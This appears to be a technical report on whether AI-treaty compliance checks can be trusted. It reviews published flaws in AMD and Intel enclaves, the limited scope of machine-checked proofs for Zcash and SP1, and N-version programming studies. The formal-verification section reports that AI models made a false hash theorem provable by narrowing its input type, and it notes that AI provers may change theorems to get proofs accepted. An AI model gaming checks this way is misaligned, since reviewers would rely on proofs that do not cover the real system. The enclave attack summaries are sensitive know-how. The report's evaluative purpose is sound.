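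Three other attacks since October 2025 exploited the same weak point, the connection between the secure processor and main memory. *RMPocalypse* needed a single write to the ownership table while AMD's protection of it was incomplete. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) made the secure processor write values the attacker chose. XCA's *Staleus* (2026) made the secure processor and the main cores read different contents from the same memory. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* appears to describe the *Staleus* flaw and lists AMD's fourth- and fifth-generation server chips as affected.

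A patch can fix each of these flaws, and the version number in later reports shows that the patch is installed. But after five flaws of the same kind in little more than a year, an inspecting state should expect another.

### The root seed on EPYC Milan

All of this assumes that the version number in a report is true. AMD protects it through the way each chip derives its signing keys. Every chip contains a secret *root seed*, fixed in the factory, and hashes it repeatedly to get a seed for the firmware version it is running. In simplified form:

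seed for version v = root seed hashed 255 − v times

Version 20 of the firmware receives a seed made by hashing the root seed 235 times. One more hash gives the seed for version 19, but nobody can reverse a hash to get the seed for version 21. An owner who reinstalls old, faulty firmware and breaks into it therefore learns only the keys for that version and earlier ones, so an inspecting state that insists on version 21 is safe from this attack. AMD's earlier enclaves used one fixed key for all versions, so a break in any version exposed every later one too.

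Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root seed itself from EPYC Milan, the first generation to use the newer scheme. They combined two faults. One is in the chip's start-up code, which checks a signature on the encrypted firmware but does not check the decrypted result, so they could run their own code on the secure processor. AMD disclosed the fault in 2021 and raised the version number so that anyone who exploited the fault would get only the lowest seeds. But the start-up code can't be changed, and Milan chips still accept the old firmware.

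The other fault is in the fuses, the one-time switches that store the root seed. After start-up, the chip stops its firmware from reading the fuses but not from writing to them, which gave Shen and Qin two ways to recover the seed. They needed full control of the machine's software, including the memory chip that holds the firmware, but did not need to open the case. With the seed, they could sign a report for any firmware version, including those AMD has not yet released.

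AMD replied that an internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary", because the attack starts from a flaw AMD had already disclosed. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) adds that the first step is "not possible on modern firmware". That is true of a machine that always runs modern firmware, but the owner chooses which firmware to install and needs the old version only long enough to extract the seed. The owner can then reinstall the current version or sign its reports on a different computer.

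This is why a leaked root seed differs from an ordinary bug. An update fixes an ordinary bug, and the inspecting state can then raise the minimum version it accepts and trust the reports that meet it. After a leak, the owner can forge the version number too, and an update doesn't help because every later key comes from the same seed. The owner doesn't need an enclave either, since it can sign any hash and any verdict itself. An unfinished Groth16 key also allows forgery, but two states can generate a new key, whereas nobody can change the seed in a Milan chip.

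The leak is also undetectable from outside, because the chip can go on producing accurate reports. A state could extract the seeds from its machines before an agreement begins, install the latest firmware, and then present the machines for use under the agreement. The inspecting state could not distinguish them from untouched ones, so it would have to refuse every Milan chip.

Each chip has its own seed, and each report identifies the chip, so a seed stolen from one chip can't produce reports in another's name. If the two states agreed on a list of accepted chips that included only newer generations, a stolen Milan seed would be useless. Shen and Qin find that AMD's Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips also check the firmware after decrypting it, which blocks the first step of their attack.

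### Vendors' threat models and an owner who cheats

Vendors publish a *threat model* that states which attackers their enclaves are meant to resist. Intel's and AMD's both include a malicious hypervisor and BIOS, which is why AMD repaired Fabricked and is repairing Mior. A treaty needs this protection because the inspected state would control the hypervisor and BIOS. AMD's threat model excludes anyone with physical access to the machine. That exclusion is reasonable for a cloud company, which guards its buildings against outsiders, but not for a treaty, where the machine's owner is the one suspected of cheating.

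This exclusion affects which flaws get repaired. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* acknowledges that an attacker with access to the motherboard could defeat an enclave's protection, and states that AMD plans no repair because the attack is outside the threat model. AMD sometimes goes further, and its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) announces extra protection against another attack that requires physical access and is also out of scope. Two states could not count on AMD to do this each time, since it has not promised to.

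Physical attacks are also getting easier. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a small, cheap circuit board that fits between a server and its memory and can be installed in minutes. The board drops selected writes to memory. Memory encryption on these servers hides data but does not verify that it is current, so the processor accepts the old data. On Intel's enclaves, De Meulemeester and colleagues used the board to turn on debugging and forge attestation reports.

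A lost write could also change a compliance verdict. Suppose the limit is 10^26 operations and the checking program's total stands at 8×10^25. The next log adds 4×10^25, so the program writes 1.2×10^26 to memory, which is over the limit. If that write disappears, the program will later read back 8×10^25 and continue from there. A run that broke the limit could then pass, even with a correct program and a valid report. An attacker would have to make exactly the right write disappear, which is difficult, but a state could buy identical machines to practise on.

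An attacker with physical access also has another way to get a root seed. Shen and Qin mention that researchers had earlier extracted keys from the Zen 1 to Zen 3 generations by disturbing the chip's power supply at a precise moment. Joint custody of the machine would make such attacks much harder.

Intel also does not promise availability, because a machine's owner can always deny an enclave the resources it needs. An inspected state could stop a check that was about to report a breach, then blame a power failure. The agreement would need a rule for this, perhaps requiring an interrupted check to run again within a day on the same records and allowing an inspection after repeated failures.

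Relying on an enclave also means trusting its vendor. Trust in every AMD attestation report depends on a root key that AMD holds, so AMD could certify a key that belongs to no real chip. Intel and AMD are both American companies. In an agreement between the United States and a rival, the rival would have to trust that no one had pressured either company, which a firmware review could not confirm.

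### Patches, deadlines and early warning

To restore trust in an enclave after a flaw is found, the vendor writes a repair, the server maker packages it, and the owner installs it, often with a reboot. The vendor then updates the version information, and the party that checks the reports raises the minimum version it accepts. For CVE-2025-30513, Intel supplied the repaired module between September and December 2025. The flaw was made public on 10 February 2026, and Intel planned to wait until after that date to begin the process that lets customers tell repaired machines from unrepaired ones. An inspecting state that relied on Intel's classification alone would presumably have accepted an unrepaired machine throughout that period.

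Intel and AMD release these repairs often. Kovacs (2026), in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*, counted more than 50 notices from the two companies in November 2026, covering over 200 vulnerabilities, including critical ones in Intel's TDX software. Some of the vulnerabilities had no repair yet. As with the reference verifier, the agreement would have to allow quick updates. For firmware, this means letting the inspecting state raise the minimum version at short notice. The inspected state would need a reasonable time to update, and verdicts reached during that time would be provisional until it repeated the checks on the repaired firmware.

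Secrecy before disclosure is harder to handle. AMD knew of Fabricked for about eight months before it published a notice. Shen and Qin reported the first part of their attack on 6 January 2026, and AMD asked them to keep it secret until 12 May. Vendors keep flaws secret so that customers can update before attackers learn of them, and this works reasonably well for cloud customers. In a treaty, one state may learn of a flaw before the other, either because the vendor is in its territory or because its experts study an update before the vendor explains it. ZODL hid the Orchard repair behind a temporary halt because it worried that someone would find the flaw by studying the update.

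Two states could ask the vendor to tell them both about a flaw at the same time. That would reduce the advantage of the vendor's home state, but it would also alert an inspected state that wanted to cheat. The inspecting state could protect itself by refusing all reports from the affected chips until the repair was ready, but it would have no verdicts in the meantime.

### What an enclave's report leaves out

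Sound firmware still leaves gaps in the layer above it, because the hash in a report does not cover everything an application uses. When a virtual machine starts, the host gives its operating system a set of ACPI tables, which describe the hardware and can also contain small programs that the operating system runs. Shen and Qin note that the hash taken at start-up leaves these tables out, and that another team showed how a malicious host could use them to run its own code inside an enclave. The hash would still match the agreed software. AMD's enclaves offer internal privilege levels that can isolate such code from the rest of the enclave. A checking program that ran without a general-purpose operating system might avoid the problem.

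A different gap affects a deployed service, Meta's Private Processing, which runs AI features on private WhatsApp messages inside enclaves so that Meta cannot read them. A user's phone checks an attestation report before sending anything, and its connection is supposed to lead to the enclave that produced the report. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that an attacker could silently divert such a connection to a compromised machine. The phone would verify a genuine enclave but encrypt its data for the compromised machine.

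The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. The flaw, which is rated high severity, also affects Contrast, a product of Edgeless Systems. It arises because the protocol checks which software is running but not where, so even a fully correct attestation does not include the location.

The same omission would help an inspected state that wanted to cheat. It could train a model over the limit in one building and run the agreed program, unmodified and in a genuine enclave, on a machine elsewhere that held only harmless records. The report would carry the correct program hash, a current firmware version and an accurate verdict on the harmless records. A list of accepted chips, each in a place that inspectors had visited, would tie the report to a particular machine. A random number from the inspecting state, included in the signed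 report, would show that the report was new. Hashes of the records would also help, as they do with zero-knowledge proofs, if the inspected state had handed them over during training.

None of these additions shows that the records were complete when the inspected state made them, because the enclave reads whatever logs its owner provides and attests only to the program that read them.

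## What machine-checked proofs of checking code covered

Reviewers and automatic tools find flaws one at a time, and a clean result doesn't show how many they missed. Formal verification is meant to prove that a circuit or program gives the right answer on every input, including those a dishonest prover would choose. In 2025 and 2026 several teams announced such proofs for Zcash's circuit and for zkVMs, but some of the proofs covered less than the announcements suggested. A few weeks before Taylor Hornby found the flaw in Orchard, one developer published a proof about the calculation that contained it.

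### Proving the zero test

The zero test from the toy treaty circuit is small enough to verify by hand. Its constraints are

out = 1 − x·w

x·out = 0

and its specification is that out must be 1 if x is 0, and 0 otherwise. The soundness theorem connects the two. For all x, w and out in the field, if both constraints hold, then out has the value that the specification requires. If x is 0, the first constraint becomes out = 1. If x is not 0, the second constraint forces out to be 0, because in a finite field a product is 0 only when one of its factors is.

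That short argument covers all 912,673 combinations of x, w and out in the field of 97 elements. It also works in Circom's field, which has too many combinations for any computer to try. It includes the choice w = 0, which honest software never makes. If the constraint x·out = 0 is deleted, the proof cannot be finished for nonzero x, and anyone who attempts it soon notices that x = 5 and w = 0 give out = 1. A completeness theorem instead establishes that for every x some w satisfies both constraints.

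Real circuits have far too many constraints for proofs on paper, so engineers write the proofs in a *proof assistant*, a program that checks every step. Most of the work on zkVMs uses Lean, which Leonardo de Moura started in 2013. Lean's shared mathematics library holds more than 270,000 theorems, according to Lean (2026). Only a small part of Lean, the *kernel*, has to be correct for a checked proof to be reliable, and people who don't trust it can recheck the proof with an independent kernel.

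Machine-checked proofs suit two states that distrust each other, because either can write the proof, or have an AI system write it, and the other only has to run the checker. The checker confirms that the proof establishes the theorem, but people have to decide whether it is the right theorem. To do that, they need to read the specification, the theorem's *hypotheses* (the conditions under which it holds) and its *axioms* (the statements that Lean accepts without proof).

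A theorem's hypothesis can exclude the case in which the program fails. Suppose a state wants to prove that the checking program with the 32-bit counter returns "compliant" only when the total is at most 100,000,000 units. No proof exists, because a total of 4,300,000,000 wraps around and passes. If the state adds the hypothesis that the total is below 4,294,967,296, the theorem becomes true and easy to prove, and Lean accepts the proof, but the program still passes a total of 4,300,000,000.

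A bad axiom does more damage, since it can make every theorem provable. *Formal verification of the Intmax protocol in Lean*, a proof about a blockchain protocol, contains an axiom that anything computationally infeasible is false. Cryptographers reason this way informally when they act as if no two files have the same hash because nobody can find such a pair. As a formal axiom, it leads to a contradiction, because there are more possible files than hashes and such pairs must exist. The project's developers acknowledge this and prevent Lean's automation from using the axiom. Two states that received such a proof would have to check every place where it relied on the axiom.

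### Where the model comes from

Developers usually write circuits in Rust or a circuit language, but a Lean theorem is about a *model* of the circuit, a description of it in Lean. Kolozyan and colleagues distinguish four ways to make such a model.

| How the team makes the model | Examples | What the team has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| A tool captures the constraints as the circuit software builds them and exports them | SP1, OpenVM | The export tool |
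| A compiler translates the source through an intermediate language | RISC Zero's circuits | The translation |
| A person or an AI model writes the circuit out again | zkWasm, Jolt | That the copy matches the original |
| The team writes the circuit itself in the proof assistant | Circuits in Clean, a Lean framework | Whatever software processes the circuit afterwards |

An exported model stays closest to the circuit that runs, but the export flattens the circuit into a long list of equations, which makes the proofs longer and harder to reuse. Nethermind's *Formal Verification of Halo2 Circuits in Lean* (2025) announced a tool of this kind for halo2, the proof system that Orchard uses. Kolozyan and colleagues report that the work exposed a critical bug in a hash circuit from the blockchain project Scroll.

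Translators can handle ordinary Rust as well as constraints. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes a pipeline that converts production cryptographic code to Lean and leaves much of the proving to AI systems. The available tools handle only part of the Rust language, though, and they treat hand-tuned code, such as embedded assembly, as opaque. Nobody can prove the translation correct, because Rust has no complete formal definition.

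Researchers usually test a handwritten model against the original code to catch mismatches. The team that modelled Jolt's lookup tables compared every entry in tables with at most 65,536 entries, and random entries in larger tables.

Writing the circuit in the proof assistant avoids the need for a separate model. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) shows the zero test in Clean, where the developer writes the constraints, the rule for computing w and the specification together, and must then supply the proof. Companies with a working circuit hesitate to rewrite it, but two states writing a treaty's circuit from scratch have no earlier version to preserve, so this would probably be their best choice.

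The specification also needs a source, which is relatively easy to find for a hash circuit. Sun (2026) explains in *Formally Verifying OpenVM's Keccak and SHA-2 Circuits* that OpenVM's developers wrote their specifications from published standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, then audited the specifications against them. No such standard defines a training run, so the two states would have to write that specification themselves.

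### The Orchard proof that came before the flaw

The developer, oxarbitrage, wrote six sets of Lean proofs about Orchard and left no part unfinished. One theorem concerned the component with the missing constraint, variable-base multiplication, which computes [k]P for a point P not fixed in advance. According to oxarbitrage, the theorem is that "the bit-by-bit computation equals standard scalar multiplication".

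That was true even while the circuit was broken. The calculation uses a single base at every step, but the circuit had a separate copy of the base in each row, and nothing forced those copies to equal the real one. A model of the calculation has no place for a false base, such as the 7 in the earlier example, so no theorem about that model can rule it out.

A theorem that could have exposed the flaw would have the same form as the one for the zero test: for every table that satisfies the circuit's constraints, the output equals k times the base supplied by the rest of the circuit. The table with the 7s satisfies the constraints, so this theorem is false for the old circuit and the proof would have failed. Proving it requires a model that contains Orchard's actual constraints, and oxarbitrage describes no step that imports them from Zcash's Rust code. Nethermind had announced its export tool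 almost eleven months before Hornby's discovery and named Zcash among the users of halo2.

Another theorem in the collection, which oxarbitrage calls the formal proof of double-spend prevention, states that two notes with the same nullifier and the same key nk have the same commitment. This prevents two different notes from sharing a nullifier, which would leave one of them unspendable. It does not rule out the double-spending that the Orchard flaw allowed, because the flaw gave one note several nullifiers, each with a different nk, and the theorem applies only when nk stays the same.

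oxarbitrage was open about what the proofs assumed. The post contains a table of every axiom with a reason for each, and it acknowledges that the full security of halo2 remained unproved. The table gave readers no warning of the Orchard flaw because the gap was in the model, and a model is a definition, which Lean doesn't list as an assumption. The description of the multiplication theorems as "circuit-to-specification equivalence theorems" would have led most readers to think that somebody had checked the circuit.

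### Proofs about the corrected circuit

In June 2026 zkSecurity spent a week auditing the repaired circuit with two consultants, and used much of that time to model the whole circuit in Clean. zkSecurity's *Audit of Zcash* (2026) reports finished proofs of soundness and completeness for the whole circuit. The proofs assume one axiom, the number of points on the elliptic curve, which oxarbitrage's proofs also assume. Lean's library lacks the standard algorithm for counting the points, but Zcash's developers have confirmed the number with other software, so the axiom is a small risk.

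The proof covers a model of the circuit, which the team ported from Rust by hand with the help of AI. No mechanical check connects this model to the code that Zcash runs, and zkSecurity concedes that it could accidentally have verified a different circuit. An AI that recognises what the code is meant to do might add a constraint that the programmer forgot, and the proof would then succeed even though the real circuit is still broken. zkSecurity thinks that its process would have exposed any soundness gap in the circuit as a whole with very high probability. A good test of this would be to port the 2022 circuit in the same way and see whether the proof fails.

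The specifications are the other weak point. zkSecurity's staff reviewed and helped write the specification for the whole circuit, but not all the specifications for its smaller components. In one example from the audit, zkSecurity got the hash component to return −Q instead of the correct point Q, because the component leaves one coordinate free when the message is empty. A theorem that the circuit hashes every message correctly is therefore false.

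The AI models that did the porting got around this by giving the message the type "list of n + 1 pieces", where n can be 0 or more. This type rules out empty messages, which made the theorem provable. The theorem is enough for Orchard, but a developer who reused the component elsewhere might believe that its proof was general. The restriction would not appear in a list of the theorem's hypotheses and axioms, because it is in the type of the input. The team knew of the problem because its AI auditor had flagged it separately.

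AI-written proofs make this kind of narrowing more likely, because the easiest way for an AI system to get a proof accepted may be to change the theorem. Sun's team uses AI agents for its proofs and guards against this with a *comparator*, a program that checks that each finished proof proves the theorem people approved. The comparator would not have helped with the empty message unless somebody had already written and approved a theorem for that component. Succinct's *VEIL*, by Dalal, Hemo and colleagues, warns readers that AI produced most of its Lean proofs about a new protocol, that nothing formally guarantees that the proofs match the paper or any implementation, and that people have to audit this.

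### What the Ironwood announcement claimed

zkSecurity planned to remove both limitations in further work with the Tachyon Foundation, which had paid for the audit. The new model was to be checked mechanically against halo2's constraints, and people were to review the specifications at every level. By then Zcash's developers were preparing Ironwood, the pool that replaced Orchard, and had promised a proof to go with it. Zooko Wilcox announced that the project was close to a mathematical proof that the latest pools contained no undetectable counterfeiting bugs. The price of ZEC rose more than 12 percent that day, as The Block's *ZEC jumps 12% as Zcash nears mathematical proof against hidden counterfeit bugs* (2026) records. The proof was not yet finished. An announcement can evidently be worth a great deal of money before anyone outside has read the theorem.

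When Ironwood opened on 28 July, The Block's *Zcash activates Ironwood upgrade, launching new shielded pool after Orchard vulnerability* (2026) quoted the cryptographer Sean Bowe as saying that the collaboration had eliminated "all sources of undetectable counterfeiting bugs from the new Ironwood protocol". He also said that soundness of the proof system "would have been great on its own", so his claim covered more than a verified circuit.

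A claim that broad depends on several conditions. The circuit must accept only legitimate payments, and the proof system must stop anyone from proving a false statement about that circuit. Any theorem about the proof system must also assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve, because nobody can prove that they are. The software that people run must match the protocol in the theorem. When Kolozyan and colleagues surveyed the field in July, nobody had yet connected a machine-checked proof of a proof system's security to a production implementation.

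Bowe's wording covers only undetectable bugs in the protocol, but Zcash's nodes contain a lot of other code that handles money. In June the firm Runtime Verification proposed to verify the routines that add and subtract amounts in one of the node programs. The firm's *Grant Application* warns that a bug in these routines could create or destroy coins. Somebody would probably notice such a bug, since the amounts that enter and leave a pool are public, but people holding the coins could still lose money.

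Documentation by Zcash (2026), online by mid-June, described Ironwood as running a formally verified Orchard circuit. zkSecurity's one-week audit was only just ending then, and its report, with the two limitations, came a month later. zkSecurity's *Audit Reports* lists a later engagement to attack the proof itself, Adversarial Testing of the Ironwood Formal Verification, dated 4 September, more than five weeks after the pool opened. Two states would want that kind of test done before they relied on a proof like this.

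### Succinct's 62 instructions

Verifying a zkVM is more attractive than verifying a single circuit, because one proof about the processor applies to every program that runs on it. In October 2025 Succinct announced that it and Nethermind had verified "the correctness of the entire core" of SP1 Hypercube, the newest version of its zkVM. The announcement listed 62 RISC-V instructions. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports development of the Ethereum blockchain, published a review of the Lean code in May 2026. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, found complete and correct proofs for 51 instructions.

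SP1 divides its circuit into *chips*, each of which handles one group of instructions. Each row in a chip's table represents one instruction that the program executed. The theorem for ADD, the addition instruction, is roughly that if any row of the addition table satisfies all the constraints, is not padding, and matches the machine's state before the instruction, then SP1 and the official RISC-V specification agree on the machine's state afterwards. The constraints were exported automatically from SP1's Rust code, so the model is close to the real circuit. The earlier Orchard proof needed a theorem of this form.

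| Instructions | Number | State of the proof in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 for arithmetic and logic, JAL (a jump), 6 branches, 4 stores | 51 | Complete and correct |
| SLTI | 1 | Theorem with contradictory hypotheses |
| LB, LBU | 2 | Unfinished |
| LH, LHU, LW, LWU | 4 | Unfinished, with the wrong specification |
| LUI, AUIPC, LD | 3 | No theorem |
| JALR | 1 | Theorem that excludes some valid inputs |

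Nethermind, the outside firm, was responsible for the 41 arithmetic and logic instructions and completed 40. Succinct was responsible for the remaining 21 and completed 11.

SLTI compares a number with a small constant. The theorem about it assumed both that a certain cell in the row was 0 and that the same cell was 1. Someone had copied a line from the proof for a related instruction, and Lean automatically added the leftover condition to the new theorem. No row can satisfy both conditions, so the theorem was *vacuous*, meaning it applied to no rows. Lean accepted it because anything follows from a contradiction, and would have accepted it for a broken circuit too. Once Gunton's colleagues corrected the line, the proper theorem was easy to prove, so the circuit itself had been correct.

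The load instructions fetch data from memory. LH should fetch two bytes and LW four, but the Lean specifications for LH, LW and their two variants described fetching only one. For example, the number 300 is stored as two bytes, 44 and 1, since 44 + 1 × 256 = 300. A correct LH returns 300, but the specification required 44. It should be impossible to prove that a correct circuit meets this specification. The proofs for these four instructions were unfinished, as were those for LB and LBU. They depended on steps marked `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

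These gaps would matter to a treaty because any program that reads training records has to load them from memory, and none of the seven load instructions had a complete, correct proof. LD, which loads 64-bit numbers, had no theorem, and even the checking program with the repaired 64-bit counter would have relied on it.

### A jump that the theorem left out

The RISC-V instruction JALR makes a program jump to the sum of a stored number and an offset. The RISC-V rules require the processor to set the lowest binary digit of the sum to 0 before jumping. If the stored number is 1000 and the offset is 1, the sum is 1001 and the program should jump to 1000. SP1 left out this step, and its prover crashed because 1001 is not a multiple of 4.

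The theorem for JALR was true despite the bug because it assumed that the unadjusted sum is a multiple of 4, and the missing step makes no difference for such sums. According to a comment in the code, this assumption was still unproved, and a newer version of SP1 would allow a proof. The reviewers found the bug by running the official RISC-V test suite, in which SP1 passed 62 of 64 tests. The other failed test was for an instruction that SP1 has never supported.

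Gunton points out that the project set out to prove only soundness, and this bug was a failure of completeness. The constraints would reject the run, so nobody could use the bug to pass off a false result. Compilers also almost never produce such jumps. In a treaty check, the worst outcome would be a missing verdict, though an inspected state that wanted a technical excuse could still use that. Succinct fixed the bug in its next release. The hypothesis about the 32-bit counter has the same form, but the inputs it excludes are the false passes. A reader therefore has to work out what happens when a hypothesis fails.

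After this discovery Alex Hicks, also of the Ethereum Foundation, had an AI agent list every theorem with its assumptions and judge whether each was reasonable under the RISC-V rules. This turned up the contradictory hypotheses and the wrong load widths, which Gunton thinks a manual reading of the hypotheses would have missed. A simple mechanical test for vacuity is to ask for one concrete row, taken from an honest run, that meets all the hypotheses. No such row exists for SLTI. If a rival state supplied the proof, the inspecting state should demand such an example for every theorem, because a contradiction buried in the definitions would be an easy way to hide a bug deliberately.

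### Outside the 62 theorems

Even if all 62 proofs had been perfect, they would have covered only one instruction at a time. A run consists of millions of instructions, and separate machinery links them so that a number loaded from memory is the one the program last stored there. Succinct's announcement listed the correctness of this machinery and of certain lookup tables among its assumptions.

Lean's axioms hid a further condition. SP1 has an optional memory-protection mode, and one of the four axioms is that this mode is off. The reason lies in a constraint that appears with every instruction:

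(real − trusted) · (mode − 1) = 0

Here *real* is 1 if the row is an actual instruction, and *trusted* is 1 if the circuit has checked that the instruction belongs to the loaded program. When the mode is 0, the second factor is −1, so trusted must equal real and the circuit checks every instruction. When the mode is 1, the second factor is 0 and the constraint has no effect. The proofs therefore apply only to runs in the ordinary mode. The mode is one of the run's public values, so the inspecting state should be able to confirm it for itself.

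The proofs did not cover the verifier either. The two SP1 flaws made public in April and October 2026 were in the component that compresses proofs and in the ordinary verifier. Kolozyan and colleagues also find that, across the field, proofs about instructions are the most mature, that verifiers, memory checks and the code that fills in the witness remain largely unverified, and that no zkVM has a proof covering the whole system. The best verifier result they found was Nethermind's proof that the deployed verifier of ZKsync Era, a blockchain system, matches a written specification. Nobody has proved that a verifier built to that specification rejects false statements.

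StarkWare (2026), the company that develops the technology behind the Starknet blockchain, described its Lean proofs in March as a "gold standard of soundness". Those proofs guarantee that programs are translated correctly into polynomial equations. Starknet's bug was outside that translation, in the verifier, which left a subtotal out of its hash. The false proofs would still have gone through even if the Lean proofs were flawless.

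Proofs also go out of date. Gunton found no record of which version of SP1 the exported constraints came from, so a reader can't tell which release the theorems apply to. Zero-knowledge software changes several times a year, and Kolozyan and colleagues note that several verified systems are already obsolete. A treaty could require each proof to identify its exact circuit by verifying key, and require both states to rerun the export and the proofs before accepting a new key.

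### Programs inside an enclave

On the enclave route, the chip hashes the compiled file, so relying on a proof about the source code still requires trusting the compiler. Google recently showed that AI can make it practical to verify the compiled code directly. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, proved security properties of libsignal, the main implementation of the Signal messaging protocol, including that an attacker who steals a key cannot use it to read earlier messages. The proofs are about the unmodified machine code for 64-bit Arm processors. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which Lean's kernel checked. People have to trust about 26,000 lines, which contain the specifications and a formal description of how the processor behaves.

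A checking program is probably much simpler than a messaging protocol. If two states had a proof of this kind for their checking program, it would cover the compiled file whose hash appears in the attestation report, so neither state would need to trust the compiler. The same approach would work for a zkVM, whose Image ID also identifies a compiled program. But Intel's and AMD's enclaves use a different instruction set from Arm's, so the states would also need a formal description of those processors.

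Reading 26,000 lines is tedious but feasible. At 100 lines an hour, it would take one person 260 hours, and each state could assign several people. People don't need to read the 6.5 million lines of proof, because a machine checks them.

Even a program with a proof relies on some unproved code. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* describes 105 million random tests of software verified in Lean. The tests found no memory errors in the verified software, but they found a bug in Lean's *runtime*, the support code that runs alongside every Lean program. They also found that a crafted file could make an unverified parser fail. A treaty's checking program would need a parser for the training logs, which the inspected state writes.

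### What a proof about firmware would need

Google and Microsoft reviewed Intel's TDX module for flaws but did not try to prove that none remained. The flaws they found suggest that a useful theorem would cover how commands interact. In the worst one, the module checked that debugging was off, paused, and then let another command turn debugging on. Each command could have met its own specification, so theorems that covered one command at a time, as SP1's covered one instruction at a time, could have been correct and still missed the flaw.

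The module needs an *invariant*, a property that every command preserves in every state, including the paused state of a half-finished move. Here the invariant would be that once the module has checked that debugging is off, debugging stays off for as long as the enclave exists. An attempt to prove this would have failed at the set-up command. But someone first has to think to write the property down and include the paused state in the model. An engineer who forgot about the pause when writing the code could forget it again when writing the model.

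The AMD flaws are harder to catch with a proof. Any model of firmware makes assumptions about the hardware, most naturally that a value written to memory will be there when the firmware reads it again. Fabricked and Mior both diverted the secure processor's writes to the ownership table. A proof that relied on this assumption would have succeeded in both cases, but the enclave would still have been open to attack. To catch these flaws, the model would have to include the chip's internal routing and everything an untrusted BIOS can do to it, which only the vendor knows in full detail.

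Some of the code is also unavailable to outsiders, such as Intel's MCHECK, whose source even Google's reviewers could not read. A perfect proof about current firmware would not restore trust in AMD's Milan chips, because AMD cannot change their faulty start-up code.

A proof about one version of firmware doesn't carry over to the next, so a vendor would also have to rerun its proofs for every release. When the vendor fixes a flaw, the inspecting state wants to require the new version at once. Without a new proof, it has to choose between the old version, which has a known flaw, and the new one, which has no proof.

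## Independent implementations and the errors they share

Reviewers miss bugs, and machine-checked proofs cover only part of a system, so two states might run two different checks and accept a verdict only when both agree. They could ask for an enclave's report and a zero-knowledge proof of the same program, or each could write its own checking program from the agreed specification. The benefit depends on how often the two checks fail together. Software engineers have studied this since the late 1970s, mostly for safety-critical systems such as aircraft. In their method, *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run on every input, and the majority answer is used.

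### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The case for N-version programming rested on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this statistically in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. It had to evaluate 15 conditions, many geometric, such as whether a set of radar points fits inside a circle of a given size.

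Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Each was given a different set so that the tests would not filter out mistakes the students shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program. Each program produced 241 outputs per input, and any wrong output counted as a failure.

The programs were individually very good. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). This actually happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, far too large to be due to chance.

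If two states each have one checker, what matters most is how often a pair of programs fails together. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that an average pair failed together on about 13 inputs in a million, compared with about 0.36 if the programs had failed independently. Adding a second program therefore cut failures about fiftyfold, instead of the almost two-thousandfold expected with independent failures. Some of these joint failures may have involved different wrong outputs, which a comparison would expose. But a compliance verdict has only two possible values, so two checkers that are both wrong always agree.

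Each shared mistake appeared in programs from both universities, so the mistakes did not come from one university's teaching. For example, several students tested whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle between them, but forgot that the angle can be 180 degrees as well as 0. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis, and did not find the specification at fault. Even the most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as others.

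They concluded that the assumption of independence was false for this problem, so an N-version system may be less reliable than the theory predicts. They did not conclude that the method was useless.

### The criticism and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped propose N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the experiment. They argued that its student programmers had worked casually on a small problem, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own experiment, in which six teams each wrote a flight-control program in a different language. Of the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

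Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that counting identical faults measures the wrong thing, because a vote compares outputs and different faults in different parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input. They could find no test of independence in the published results of the UCLA experiment, which had simulated use with only 1,000 inputs. They also cited a NASA study of 20 programs, written by a method close to the UCLA one, which also found that failures were not independent. John Kelly, one of the critics, was in the group that ran the NASA study.

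Knight and Leveson's reply is convincing on independence but, as they partly concede, weaker on how far the result generalizes, because all the experiments on both sides used students and small programs.

### The same experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (June 2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students. They gave the original specification to 23 models running in five coding tools and asked each for versions in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those never failed on the million inputs.

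When the versions did fail, they often failed together. Two or more failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Of the 1,128 possible pairs of versions, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs. This happened in 15 percent of the pairs written with the same tool and 10 percent of those written with different tools, so using different tools helped only a little.

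Most of the shared failures came from one mistake. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many versions instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is much larger when the points are nearly in a line. Ron and colleagues attribute many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, but this mistake looks like an ordinary geometry error that a clearer specification might not have prevented.

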